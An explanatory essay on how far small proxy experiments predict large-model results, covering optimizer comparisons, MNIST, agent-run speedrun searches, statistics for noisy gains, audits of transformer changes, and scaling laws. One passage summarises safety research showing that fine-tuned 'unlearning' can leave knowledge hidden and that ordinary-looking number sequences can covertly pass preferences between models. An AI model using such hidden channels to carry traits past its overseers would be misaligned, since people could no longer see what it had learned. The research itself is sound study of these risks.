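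One such feature is the number of training tokens (pieces of text, often whole words) per model parameter. A ratio of about 20 is known as Chinchilla optimal, after the model whose developers recommended it. Wen and colleagues point out that developers train real models at anywhere from 1 to more than 50 times that ratio, while optimizer papers typically test only at the ratio itself. They therefore compared optimizers at 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the Chinchilla ratio. They also warn against comparing optimizers partway through training, because their ranking can change as the learning rate falls towards the end. Stopping every run at the halfway point saves compute but would miss any such change.

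### Should a good idea work on MNIST?

*Omniscaling to MNIST*, a blog post by an AI safety researcher, proposes a much stricter test. The post argues that nobody knows what powerful future AI systems will look like, but a really good idea should work at every scale, including on MNIST. Anyone who comes across a clever idea should therefore try it on MNIST, and drop it if it doesn't apply or doesn't work. If it works, it might be good and deserves a more realistic test.

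The author gives two reasons. One is speed, since the post's code trains 256 small models for 10 passes through the data in 15 seconds on a single chip. The other is that the test weeds out ideas that depend on accidental features of today's language models. MNIST experiments also helped establish dropout, Adam, convolutional networks and the existence of adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a model fail.

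The author also describes three safety projects to which they contributed:

- *Gradient routing* controls which parts of a model learn from which data, so that a known part of the network ends up holding a particular skill. The team got it working on MNIST within hours of having the idea, spent months extending it to language models, and sometimes tried those later experiments on MNIST first.
- *Distillation after unlearning* concerns models that developers have trained to appear ignorant of something. Two team members took a digit classifier and fine-tuned it until its outputs almost matched those of a model that had never seen the digits 2 to 9. The classifier still relearned those digits much more easily than that model did. Even a near-perfect imitation of ignorance had left the knowledge in place. Training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one, which is called distillation, copies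 the behaviour without the hidden knowledge. Experiments on language models gave essentially the same results.
- *Subliminal learning* started with a language model. The team found that training GPT-4 on ordinary-looking number sequences written by another GPT model could give it a preference for a particular animal. They then built a version with digit classifiers to check whether the effect was a quirk of language models. It appeared there too, first as a bias towards predicting 0 and later as the ability to classify all ten digits.

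These MNIST results support existence claims or refute a general claim such as "a model that behaves as if it were ignorant is ignorant", and none of them ranks one method above another. They are therefore good evidence that MNIST is useful for finding and checking phenomena, but weak evidence that it is useful for telling which of two training methods is better. The author also chose these successes, and the post gives no count of ideas that worked on MNIST and failed later.

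The author admits that the assumption behind the test is false. Language models work well because they exploit features of natural language, such as its discreteness and diversity, that images of digits lack. Success on MNIST is also not enough, so the author asks anyone presenting such a result for a concrete plan to apply the method to real systems and a plausible argument that it would work there.

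A commenter on the post agrees with starting small but objects to MNIST. Even logistic regression does well on it, so networks trained on it often do nothing interesting. Testing on MNIST would reject many good ideas that only begin to work on somewhat harder problems, and accept many that work only on similarly easy datasets. Switching to a harder dataset adds little computing time, because most of the time on models this small is overhead. When another reader asked for alternatives, the suggestions included Fashion-MNIST, which has small pictures of clothing, and a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

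To illustrate the objection with invented numbers, suppose 10 out of 100 ideas would work in a large model. If 5 of those 10 and 30 of the other 90 work on MNIST, 35 ideas pass the test and one in seven of them is good. On a slightly harder dataset, 8 of the good ideas and 10 of the bad ones might work, so 18 would pass and almost half would be good. In this example, choosing among the ideas that work on MNIST is better than choosing at random, but it misses half of the good ideas. Nobody in the discussion measured the real rates.

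The author and the commenter disagree less than it seems, because the author also recommends other simple datasets, such as TinyStories for small language models. The commenter's advice is the safer default for comparing methods. The author ends by asking, of any method, what structure it exploits and how likely the target is to have that structure. This question applies to every proxy.

### What happens when a search runs against one proxy

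Choosing among five methods gives little opportunity to exploit differences between the proxy and the target. A search that tries thousands of variants and keeps the best will find some that do well by luck and others that do well only because of the proxy's peculiarities.

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) used automated search to find a new optimizer. They wrote each candidate as a short program and started with a population of 1,000, all based on AdamW. At each cycle, the search picked two programs at random, copied the better one with a small change, such as adding, deleting or altering a statement, and removed the oldest program. This worked far better than random search, where the best of more than 2 million programs was still clearly worse than AdamW.

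The image proxy was a three-layer network trained on a tenth of ImageNet, with each picture shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The text proxy was a two-layer network that read 32 tokens at a time. The target tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger. Each test took at most about 20 minutes on one of Google's AI chips, and a search ran on 100 chips for about three days. It generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but had to test only 20,000 to 30,000, because most of the rest were equivalent to programs it had already tested.

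To see whether progress on the proxy carried over to larger tasks, Chen, Liang and colleagues also scored the best programs on a task about 500 times larger. At some point in a run, the score on the larger task began to fall while the proxy score kept rising, which they call *meta-overfitting*. It began after about 15% of the search in one run and about 90% in another. Half of 50 runs began to overfit early, and the runs that overfitted later found programs that worked better on the larger task.

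The researchers used two defences. The first was a funnel, in which programs that did well on the proxy went on to a task 10 times larger, and only those that beat the baseline there went on to one 100 times larger. The second was to simplify the winners by deleting statements that had little or no effect, on the intuition that simpler programs generalise better. In one program, removing an arcsine and a step that limited the size of gradients did not reduce quality.

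The optimizer that remained, Lion, keeps a running average of past gradients, blends in the current one and uses only the sign of the result. Apart from weight decay, every parameter therefore moves the same distance at each step. Lion needs less memory than AdamW, which keeps two running averages. It raised the accuracy of an image model trained on ImageNet from 75.5% to 77.4%, and on a much larger image collection it matched AdamW's results with as little as a fifth of the compute.

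Lion's gains did not carry over everywhere. On two modest text datasets, it trained language models 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the standard optimizer. But for models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters trained on a very large text collection, the two optimizers gave the same prediction error throughout training. They also performed about equally on a text-to-image model and on a task of filling in missing words. Chen, Liang and colleagues point out that these three cases all had huge, high-quality datasets, which may leave less room for optimizers to differ.

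The proxy may have contributed, because when the researchers gave it less data, the search tended to find optimizers that were better at preventing overfitting, which matters less when data is plentiful. The image model trained with Lion fits this pattern, since it made more errors on training images than the model trained with AdamW, but fewer on new images. This can't be the whole explanation, because Lion also did well on a collection of 300 million images.

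A funnel can only select from the candidates that the search proposes. The search by Chen, Liang and colleagues lacked the functions needed to build advanced optimizers that transform gradients with matrices, so it could not propose them. In the later comparison by Wen and colleagues, all the fastest optimizers were of that type.

### AI agents that search on small language models

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent do this kind of search. The agent ran 700 experiments on a small language model in two days and found 20 changes that sped up training (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). Karpathy applied all of them to a larger but still fairly small model, which then trained 11% faster.

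The changes were modest. Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* lists a missing multiplier in one part of the network, a set of parameters without regularization, and poor settings for AdamW and for the starting values. Together, the changes cut training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The agent had mostly corrected faults in a baseline that Karpathy considered well tuned. Such corrections may transfer to a larger version of the same code, but they would not help a team whose code never had the faults. The larger model had 24 layers instead of 12, a small step compared with the distance to a frontier model. Schmid also cautions that this was not a controlled study.

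Some critics called the system a rediscovery of AutoML, the older practice of automating the search for architectures and settings. Karpathy replied that earlier methods were far weaker than a language model that can write any code and learn from its previous experiments. Either way, the proxy problem is the same. Karpathy expects AI companies to have groups of agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales", the same funnel the Lion search used.

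The company Prime Intellect tested agents on a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. In the version it used, entrants try to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible, changing only the optimizer and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs by two agents in May. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990, by combining and tuning published ideas, including some from recent human entries. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

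The agents also misused the proxy in ways that would mislead a human team. When they tried a new optimizer, they did not always retune basic settings such as the learning rate, so they may have dropped promising methods too early. One agent stopped runs before the learning rate had fallen, which is when rankings can change. The agents also rarely removed components from their recipes. After a round of tests that removed one component at a time, the best recipe improved by about 20 steps, because some components had been making it worse.

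In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs by 18 AI models without internet access. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the claimed figure for the best human entry was 2,600. The strongest agent, using Claude Fable 5, got the count down to 2,726. To guard against lucky seeds, a record counted only if the average loss over eight training runs beat the target by a set margin. Again, no run produced a fundamentally new method. The better agents also found that a gain depends on the rest of the recipe. One deleted two components behind its previous record after a new change made them useless, and another set a new record by returning to a setting it had already tuned.

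Neither project tested its winning recipes on a larger model, and Prime Intellect writes that it is not strongly convinced that methods from such contests scale. In the talk *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026), who works at Prime Intellect, said that people in the speedrun community often report that many of its methods fail at large scale. He proposed adding a stage to the loop that tests the agents' best methods on larger models and more data. However, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that the optimizer Muon went from the speedrun into large models such as Kimi K2.

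The clearest test of transfer so far concerns training time. In *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), agents searched for training programs that reach a set quality with less of some resource, such as time or text. Each candidate trained for at most 10 minutes. The researchers then retrained six of the winning programs from scratch for an hour and compared them with the original program.

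After 30 minutes, one program had reached a quality that the original needed almost 48 minutes to match, and had used 43% less text. But by the end of the hour all six were worse than the original, and four of them had lost their lead between minutes 42 and 51. Chen, Ge and colleagues mainly blame the learning rate, which in two of the programs had dropped to zero or almost zero before minute 30, so they could improve little after that. The goal of the search also mattered, because the agents had looked for programs that reach a modest quality quickly, and that goal doesn't favour programs that keep improving afterwards.

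The ideas in the programs did better than the programs themselves. Chen, Ge and colleagues collected the agents' discoveries and let an agent select, combine and modify them in a new search, this time with an hour of training per candidate. The resulting model had about 2% lower error on new text than the original at the same size. The search and the final test both used one-hour training runs, so the result doesn't show what would happen in a longer run. It does suggest that a team should retune a promising idea at the new scale before comparing it with the baseline or dropping it.

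A longer test also takes more computing, so a team with a fixed amount of it has to choose between better tests and more candidates. Chen, Ge and colleagues gave several searches for a very small model the same 20 hours of computing. The search that allowed 20 minutes per program could try 60 programs, and it found the smallest model. Searches that allowed up to 100 minutes per program tried fewer and ended with larger models that made better predictions. It makes sense to use short tests early in a search, when most ideas are bad, and then longer ones on the few that remain.

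### When to skip the proxy

Some properties do not exist in small models. A digit classifier cannot do AI research, so researchers cannot use one to study the risks of AI systems that do. *Omniscaling to MNIST* gives introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal states, as another property that requires a sufficiently large system. Researchers can also talk to a large language model about what it is doing, which they cannot do with a small classifier. A failed small experiment in these areas provides almost no evidence about the target.

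A proxy is also unnecessary when the target is easy to test directly. A company that wants a better prompt for a model it already uses can try the prompt on that model, with its own data, in minutes. Kahn describes a similar case in which Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran Karpathy's system overnight on a model and internal company data, and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments. That result doesn't have to transfer to a larger model, but it still needs to be checked on examples the search did not use, because a search can overfit a real task's test data as easily as a toy task's.

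## Checking that the improvement is real, and how often published ones survive

Some gains disappear even on the proxy when the method is compared with a well-run baseline. To rule this out, a researcher should tune the baseline as carefully as the method, run both with several seeds, compare the gain with the spread between seeds, and allow for the number of variants tried. Tuning comes first because, if the baseline is weak, extra seeds only give a more precise measurement of a misleading gap.

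### Tune the baseline as hard as the method

Pre-pretraining is a short training phase on artificial data, such as nested brackets, before a language model sees any real text. One kind of artificial data comes from neural cellular automata, which are grids of symbols that a random network updates step by step. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier result in which this data lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 5.4%. It then changed one thing in both models, making the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training much smaller. Both models improved, but the baseline without pre-pretraining improved more, and the gap closed.

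*Tuning parity* means that the method and the baseline get the same number of trials, over equally sensible ranges of settings. When Stern and colleagues chose the best starting values for each model separately, pre-pretraining still outperformed the baseline with 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, but the advantage was gone by 1 billion. The original claim therefore holds only for models trained on very little text.

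The control run needs the same care. Earlier studies trained the control on ordinary text instead of the artificial data, but reset its optimizer between the two phases, as they did for the method. Stern and colleagues found that this reset made the control worse, so they removed it.

*How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021) advises researchers to search for hyperparameters systematically instead of fiddling with them until something works, and to set aside a test set at the start and use it only once, at the end. A systematic search lets a paper state how many trials the new method and the baseline each received. If compute is short, halving the trials for both is better than cutting only the baseline's.

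### Measure the noise floor

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model three times, changing only the seed. Its average scores on 12 benchmarks were 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%. The noise floor is the standard deviation of these scores, 0.21 percentage points, which is roughly how far a typical run falls from the average.

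If the method and the baseline both have standard deviation σ, and each gets m runs, the difference between their averages has standard deviation

s = σ × √(2/m)

With σ = 0.21, s is 0.30 points for single runs and 0.17 for averages of three. The usual rule of thumb is that a gain should exceed 2s to be credible, so the smallest detectable gain is about 0.6 points with single runs and about 0.34 with three runs each. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs.

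Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise floor. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for σ here is 0.11 to 1.3 points. Ten runs with the same spread would narrow it to 0.14 to 0.38 points.

The error bars in many papers measure the uncertainty from having a limited number of test questions, not the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) kept the data, hyperparameters and test fixed and varied only the seed. The variation between training runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar, and the researchers concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their test to detect.

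*Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight random seeds and found that benchmark accuracy varied widely across seeds. Accuracy still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed.

Averages over many benchmarks vary less than scores on single ones. When Zhao and colleagues retrained their baseline on different hardware, the average over 12 tasks moved by 0.01 points, but the score on one task rose by 2.9 points and on another fell by 2.1. A paper that highlights the task with the largest gain may therefore be reporting noise.

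Research on pre-pretraining shows how much seeds matter. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained small models three times in each of many set-ups, and in most set-ups the gain varied widely between otherwise identical runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a steadier result at 3 billion parameters. The baseline scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 with three seeds, and pre-pretraining added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, far more than the baseline varied. On a grammar test, however, the effect in the same runs ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points while the baseline varied by 1.6, so those runs don't settle whether grammar improved. Running more seeds also can't answer the objection about starting values, because every seed uses the same settings and shares any weakness in them.

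### Count every variant that was tried

Suppose a researcher tries 20 changes to an optimizer and none of them has any effect. Each result is then the baseline's average plus noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the probability that all 20 results beat the baseline's average by less than x standard deviations is N(x)²⁰, where N is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The best result therefore beats the average by a median of 1.82 standard deviations and a mean of 1.87. If a digit classifier takes 50 seconds to train, with a standard deviation of 6 seconds, the best of 20 useless changes will appear to save about 11 seconds on average.

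Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, use the general formula for J tries with the same true average μ and standard deviation s:

expected best = μ + s × c(J)

| Variants tried (J) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c(J) | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

Averaging three seeds per variant divides the standard deviation s by √3, so the best of 20 useless changes would look only 1.08 single-run standard deviations better. Hyperparameter trials also count as variants. A method tuned with 50 trials and compared with a baseline that had one trial benefits from both better settings and 50 chances to be lucky.

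A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the method does nothing. With 19 useless methods and the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%, if the tests are independent. The standard correction, called the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

Selection also inflates real gains, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Let D be the measured gain, μ the true gain, s the standard deviation of D, and δ the smallest gain that a researcher accepts. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), a paper on paying people for improvements to shared code, gives the average measured gain among accepted changes:

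E[D | D ≥ δ] = μ + s × N′(z) / (1 − N(z)), with z = (δ − μ)/s

Suppose a change has a true gain of 1 point, the measured gain varies around that with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the researcher accepts only measured gains of at least 2 points. If the noise follows a bell curve, the change passes only 16% of the time. When it passes, its measured gain averages 1 + 0.242/0.159, or about 2.5 points, where 0.242 is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff and 0.159 is the chance of passing. Anyone who repeats the experiment after it passes should therefore expect a smaller gain, even if the original researchers did nothing wrong.

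In the same paper's test with a small language model, a check based on one run accepted a change 8 times in 20, even though the change only renamed a variable. In a simulated contest, the accepted gains added up to 6,974 units when the true total was 3,194. The remedy is to rerun the winner with new seeds and report only the new scores.

AI agents that do research make the same mistake. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents concluded from their experiments with the logged results. Only 16% of the results that agents read as improvements on the NanoGPT speedrun beat the best result so far, and 29% did on a chip-design task. Running the same speedrun configuration twice changed the loss by more than most of the agents' changes did. The agents then built on these false improvements in 60% of their follow-up experiments on the speedrun.

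A larger validation set also reduces how much the gain is overstated, since it makes each score less noisy. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested loops that repeatedly propose changes to a program and keep whichever version scores best. Using 256 validation examples instead of 16 reduced the overstatement by 13.6 points on one classification task and 12.5 on another. With few seeds, only the second reduction was clearly larger than chance.

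Selection can also favour lucky code. Ning and colleagues had AI agents write several programs for each of four ideas for classifying tables of data, then compared the best program for the winning idea with 12 new programs for the same idea. In one set-up, the selected code beat the baseline by 0.48 points and the new programs by 0.10. In the other, where the agents had more freedom, the gains were 0.80 and 0.35. A few tasks account for most of the difference, which was only about 0.03 points on the median task. The difference still matters for transfer, because moving a method to a larger model often means rewriting its code.

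### More than forty changes in one codebase

An audit tests published methods in a comparison run by someone other than their inventors. The best-known one covers changes to the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. By 2021 researchers had proposed many such changes, but the most widely used models included few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*

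They rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in one codebase and compared them with a baseline of 223 million parameters. With a few exceptions, each variant had about as many parameters as the baseline or did about as much arithmetic. They kept the hyperparameters fixed, except that they used a different optimizer for two groups of variants that trained much better with it. To measure noise, they ran every variant five times for an eighth of the full training.

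Most changes did not meaningfully help, but a few improved the loss by far more than the noise. The baseline's loss after the short runs was 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005. SwiGLU, which alters the nonlinear step inside each layer, lowered it to 2.127 without slowing training, and also improved results on most of the later tasks. SwiGLU is now standard and was part of the baseline that Zhao and colleagues used five years later.

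Most of the helpful changes were small ones such as SwiGLU, ones that added parameters or slowed the model down, or ones originally developed in the same codebase. The last group led Narang and colleagues to conjecture that gains may depend strongly on implementation details. They thought an unusual codebase was an unlikely explanation, because one of the transformer's inventors had written its transformer code. To check for errors in their reimplementations, they wrote to the creators of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the code was correct, though this covered only a small part of the modifications tested.

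### Nineteen newer changes at two sizes

Zhao and colleagues asked the same question about mostly newer changes. They tested 19 changes against one baseline, which they count as a 20th method. Every model had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens with the same data, optimizer and hyperparameters. They mainly measured average accuracy on the 12 benchmarks, because some changes barely affect the loss but ruin accuracy.

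They expressed each result as z, the distance from the baseline's average in units of the noise floor. Seven changes were within 2 units of the baseline, six were more than 2 above it and six more than 2 below. After the Bonferroni correction, two improvements remained:

- *Softpick* gained 0.9 points. In a transformer, each token gathers information from earlier tokens using weights that add up to one. Softpick subtracts the average weight from each of them and sets negative results to zero, so the model ignores tokens with below-average weights.
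- *HybridNorm* gained 0.7 points. It moves one of the steps that rescale the numbers passing through each layer.

Five harmful changes also remained. The worst, which lost 16 points, replaced the usual formula for the weights with one that does not make them sum to 1.

The researchers then trained the baseline and 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters without adjusting any settings. Three of the 12 broke down during training, including HybridNorm, which failed with all three seeds between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of 44,000. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures to a known problem with where HybridNorm places the rescaling step, which lets values grow too large in deep networks. They acknowledge that different settings might have prevented them.

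Of the other nine changes, seven stayed above the baseline and two stayed below it. The ranking of the seven changed a great deal, and Softpick fell from first to sixth. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.27 between the two sizes, although Spearman's formula gives −0.43 for the scores they publish. With only seven methods, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

The seven gains at 3 billion parameters, between 0.9 and 1.7 points, were all measured against a single baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, all seven gains are overstated. But to account for even the smallest gain, it would have to have scored at least 0.9 points too low, which is more than four times the noise floor at the smaller size. The seven changes therefore probably do help at 3 billion parameters, unless noise is much larger there. Because all seven had already beaten the baseline at the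 smaller size, the experiment does not show whether changes that hurt slightly at that size also hurt at 3 billion.

### How strong is the evidence for Softpick?

Softpick's first run has z = 4.47. Using the normal distribution, Zhao and colleagues get a p-value of 0.00015 after multiplying by 19. This calculation treats the noise floor as exactly known, although it was estimated from three runs.

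The t distribution allows for this. With three runs there are only two degrees of freedom, so large values of z are far more likely by chance. Dividing z by √(1 + 1/3), because the baseline's average is also uncertain, gives 3.87 and a p-value of about 0.06 before any correction. A single run would need a z of about 22 to remain significant after the correction. Only three of the 19 changes reach that, and all three are harmful. For HybridNorm, the uncorrected p-value is about 0.11.

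Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick with two more seeds and compared its three runs with three baseline runs. That test gives p = 0.0053, or 0.10 after correction. They did not apply the correction, arguing that the test concerns a single method. But they had chosen Softpick for extra runs because it was the strongest change of its type, so the correction should still account for the other 18 changes.

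| Test of Softpick against the baseline | p | p × 19 |
|---|---|---|
| One run against three, noise treated as known | 0.000008 | 0.00015 |
| One run against three, t distribution | 0.06 | 1 (the maximum) |
| Three runs against three, noise estimated separately | 0.0053 | 0.10 |
| Three runs against three, same noise assumed for all methods | 0.0006 | 0.01 |

The last row combines the spread of nine runs, three each of the baseline, Softpick and a third method. It gives a stronger result, but only if all three methods are equally noisy.

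Softpick probably helps at 1.2 billion parameters. Its worst run scored 49.05%, above the baseline's best of 48.53%, and the two new runs were on average as good as the first. The evidence is still much weaker than 0.00015 suggests. The noise floor is also somewhat uncertain, because the main text says the seeds changed the order of the data, while an appendix says the order stayed fixed. If it stayed fixed, the true noise could be larger.

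### Does a fixed recipe hide good methods?

Both audits kept the hyperparameters the same for almost every method, so a good method may look bad because the settings don't suit it. The shared settings usually come from experience with the baseline, which gives the baseline an advantage. For example, LayerScale lost 0.9 points in the newer audit, but its inventors had tuned the other settings to suit it. In the under-tuned AdamW comparisons, by contrast, the new optimizers had the advantage.

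Narang and colleagues reply that a useful change should work with any reasonable settings, and that if settings were the problem, at least a few more methods would have done well by luck. They also tried tuning one method, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two of the 25 configurations they tested improved on their first attempt. The best reduced the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182. Zhao and colleagues argue that tuning each method would again mix the effect of the method with the effect of tuning, which they wanted to avoid.

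The replies are only partly convincing. Tuning the method and the baseline equally would still allow a fair comparison, and the Universal Transformer is only one of more than 40 cases. The main obstacle to tuning is compute. Trying ten learning rates on each of 20 models would take 200 runs, and each run at 1.2 billion parameters took about 16 hours on eight chips. Running them one after another on eight chips would take more than four months, with one seed per setting.

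Testing a change with a fixed recipe shows whether it helps someone who adds it to an existing system and alters nothing else. The test is less informative about a change that shifts the best settings, as a new optimizer usually does. Failing such a test is therefore stronger evidence against a small architectural change than against an optimizer. A researcher with limited compute can tune only the learning rate on a smaller model, giving each method the same amount of tuning, although the best value may change with model size.

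### From the audits to a base rate

The audits give a rough idea of how often a published change helps other people. Zhao and colleagues put the number of meaningful improvements in the 2021 audit at about five out of more than 40 (roughly 12%). In their own audit, two of 19 changes survived the correction (11%), and one of those also trained at the larger size (5%). Counting every change more than 2 units above the baseline gives 32%. Other fields have had similar disappointments. Herrmann and colleagues cite a review that found no benefit from machine learning over logistic regression in clinical prediction, and a study in which a properly regularised older type of language model beat more recent ones.

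A prior probability of about 0.10 is reasonable for a new architectural change, though it may be somewhat low because fixed recipes hide some good methods.

Suppose a proxy passes 80% of good methods and 30% of bad ones, and that 100 of 1,000 new methods are good. The proxy passes 80 good methods and 270 bad ones, so the probability that a passing method is good is 80/350, or 0.23. If a second proxy has the same rates and its errors are independent of the first one's, it passes 64 of the 80 good methods and 81 of the 270 bad ones. The probability rises to 64/145, or 0.44, so a method that passes both proxies is still more likely to be bad than good.

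Independence is hard to achieve, because proxies usually share code, data, a baseline and the people who tuned it. A method that passes the first test because the baseline was weak will pass the second for the same reason. If half of the 270 bad methods passed because of a shared fault, all 135 of them pass again, along with 30% of the other 135. About 176 bad methods then pass the second proxy alongside the 64 good ones, so the probability that a passing method is good is only 0.27, hardly better than after one test.

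Results from benchmarks that test the same models aren't independent. As an extra check on Softpick, Zhao and colleagues tested each of the 12 benchmarks separately and combined the p-values with a formula that assumes independence, getting z = 2.85 and a one-sided p-value of 0.0022. Positive correlation between benchmarks makes this formula overstate significance, although they describe it as conservative in that case. If the correlation between the benchmark results were 0.2, the combined z would have a standard deviation of √(1 + 11 × 0.2), or 1.79, instead of 1. The corrected z would be 1.59 and the p-value about 0.06.

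A second proxy experiment gives more evidence when it differs from the first in the ways that could have produced a false improvement. Narang and colleagues recommend testing a change in several completely different codebases and on a wide variety of tasks. Having another team tune the baseline would help for the same reason.

Improving the first test can help more than adding a second one. If careful tuning, extra seeds and a correction for the number of variants cut the share of bad methods that pass from 30% to 5%, while 80% of good ones still pass, the 1,000 methods yield 80 good passes and 45 bad ones. A method that passes then has a 0.64 probability of being good, which is higher than if it had passed two independent tests of the weaker kind.

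## Predicting large models from small ones

A gain that remains after careful tuning and extra seeds may still shrink or reverse in a model a thousand times larger. Researchers often predict whether it will with a *scaling law*, a formula they fit to the losses of small models and extend to a large one.

### The formula, term by term

The most common form for language models is

L(p, d) = e + z/p^i + h/d^k

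L is the pretraining loss, p the number of parameters and d the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from finished runs. The *irreducible error*, e, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. It is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. z/p^i is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and h/d^k is the extra loss from limited training text. The exponents i and k set how quickly these two terms shrink as p and d grow.

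Suppose e is 2.0, the size term is 0.6, the text term is 0.4 and k is 0.5. Four times as much text halves the text term, so the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.8. Even unlimited text would leave a loss of 2.6, because the model's limited size would still add 0.6.

Compute, c, is proportional to p × d, since training processes every token with the whole model. With a fixed budget, a larger model therefore gets less text. At the best split, moving 1% of the budget from text to parameters changes nothing, because the size term falls by as much as the text term rises. This gives the condition i × z/p^i = k × h/d^k, and from it

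p ∝ c^(k/(i+k)), d ∝ c^(i/(i+k)), L − e ∝ c^(−ik/(i+k))

where ∝ means "grows in proportion to". If i and k are both 0.5, the loss above e shrinks as c^(−0.25). Sixteen times the compute then pays for a model four times as large, trained on four times as much text, and halves the loss above e.

### Two curves that cross

Suppose methods A and B both follow such a curve, with c measured in units of the smallest run:

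A: loss = 2.00 + 4c^(−0.25)

B: loss = 1.90 + 4.5c^(−0.25)

| Compute c | Loss of A | Loss of B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.40 | A |
| 16 | 4.00 | 4.15 | A |
| 256 | 3.00 | 3.025 | A |
| 625 | 2.80 | 2.80 | Equal |
| 10,000 | 2.40 | 2.35 | B |

The curves meet where 0.1 = 0.5c^(−0.25), which is at c = 625. B has the lower irreducible error, but its other term is larger and dominates in small runs. A researcher who stopped at c = 256 would have seen lower error from A in every run. The only warning would be that the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.025.

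Fitting the curves could reveal the crossover, but only with very accurate measurements. Suppose the researcher knows A's curve and the exponent exactly, and estimates B's curve from its runs at c = 16 and c = 256. If the measured loss at c = 256 is too high by 0.03, the estimate of B's irreducible error rises from 1.90 to 1.96, and the predicted crossover moves from c = 625 to about 8,100. If the measured loss is too high by 0.05, which is less than 2% of the loss, B's estimated irreducible error equals A's and the fitted curves never cross.

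### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

The two best-known scaling studies disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than training text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who developed Chinchilla, concluded that both should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) write in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the 2020 conclusion led to early language models being trained on too little text.

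The best way to use extra compute depends on the exponents in the formula. If they are equal, the result matches Hoffmann's, and parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. If i were 0.2 and k were 0.6, which are invented values, sixteen times the compute should go into eight times the parameters and twice the text.

In 2024 Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to differences in method, including whether to count the embedding table as parameters, how long to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and whether to tune hyperparameters separately at each size. Such choices matter most in small models, which are the ones researchers have the compute to train for a fit. The embedding table stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In the models that Lourie and colleagues trained, for example, including it would raise the parameter count of the smallest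 by 93% and that of the largest by 19%.

### Small models need far more tuning

Lourie and colleagues tested which of these choices matters most. Their main experiment covered seven model sizes, from about 4 million to 268 million parameters, and more than 3,800 configurations. All the models were trained on the same collection of educational web pages. For each configuration, they drew seven hyperparameters at random, including a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.1. They fitted the scaling law to the models of up to 34 million parameters and checked its predictions on the larger ones.

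With 4 configurations per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64, the law was clear but its predictions were weak, and with 256 they were accurate. Most researchers test far fewer configurations, which may be why others have reported that scaling laws are unreliable below about 100 million parameters.

Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law, which suggests that the earlier disagreement came less from the embedding table than from tuning. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduced the squared prediction error by 98%, but the law was recognisable without this step. The refined law predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model, eight times as large as any in the fit, with an error of about 0.0045 bits per character.

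Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rare for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A search with four random configurations therefore has a 28% chance of finding at least one such setting for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. A short search overstates the loss of small models more than that of large ones, so the fitted law exaggerates the benefit of size. When two methods are compared, a short search also favours whichever is easier to tune.

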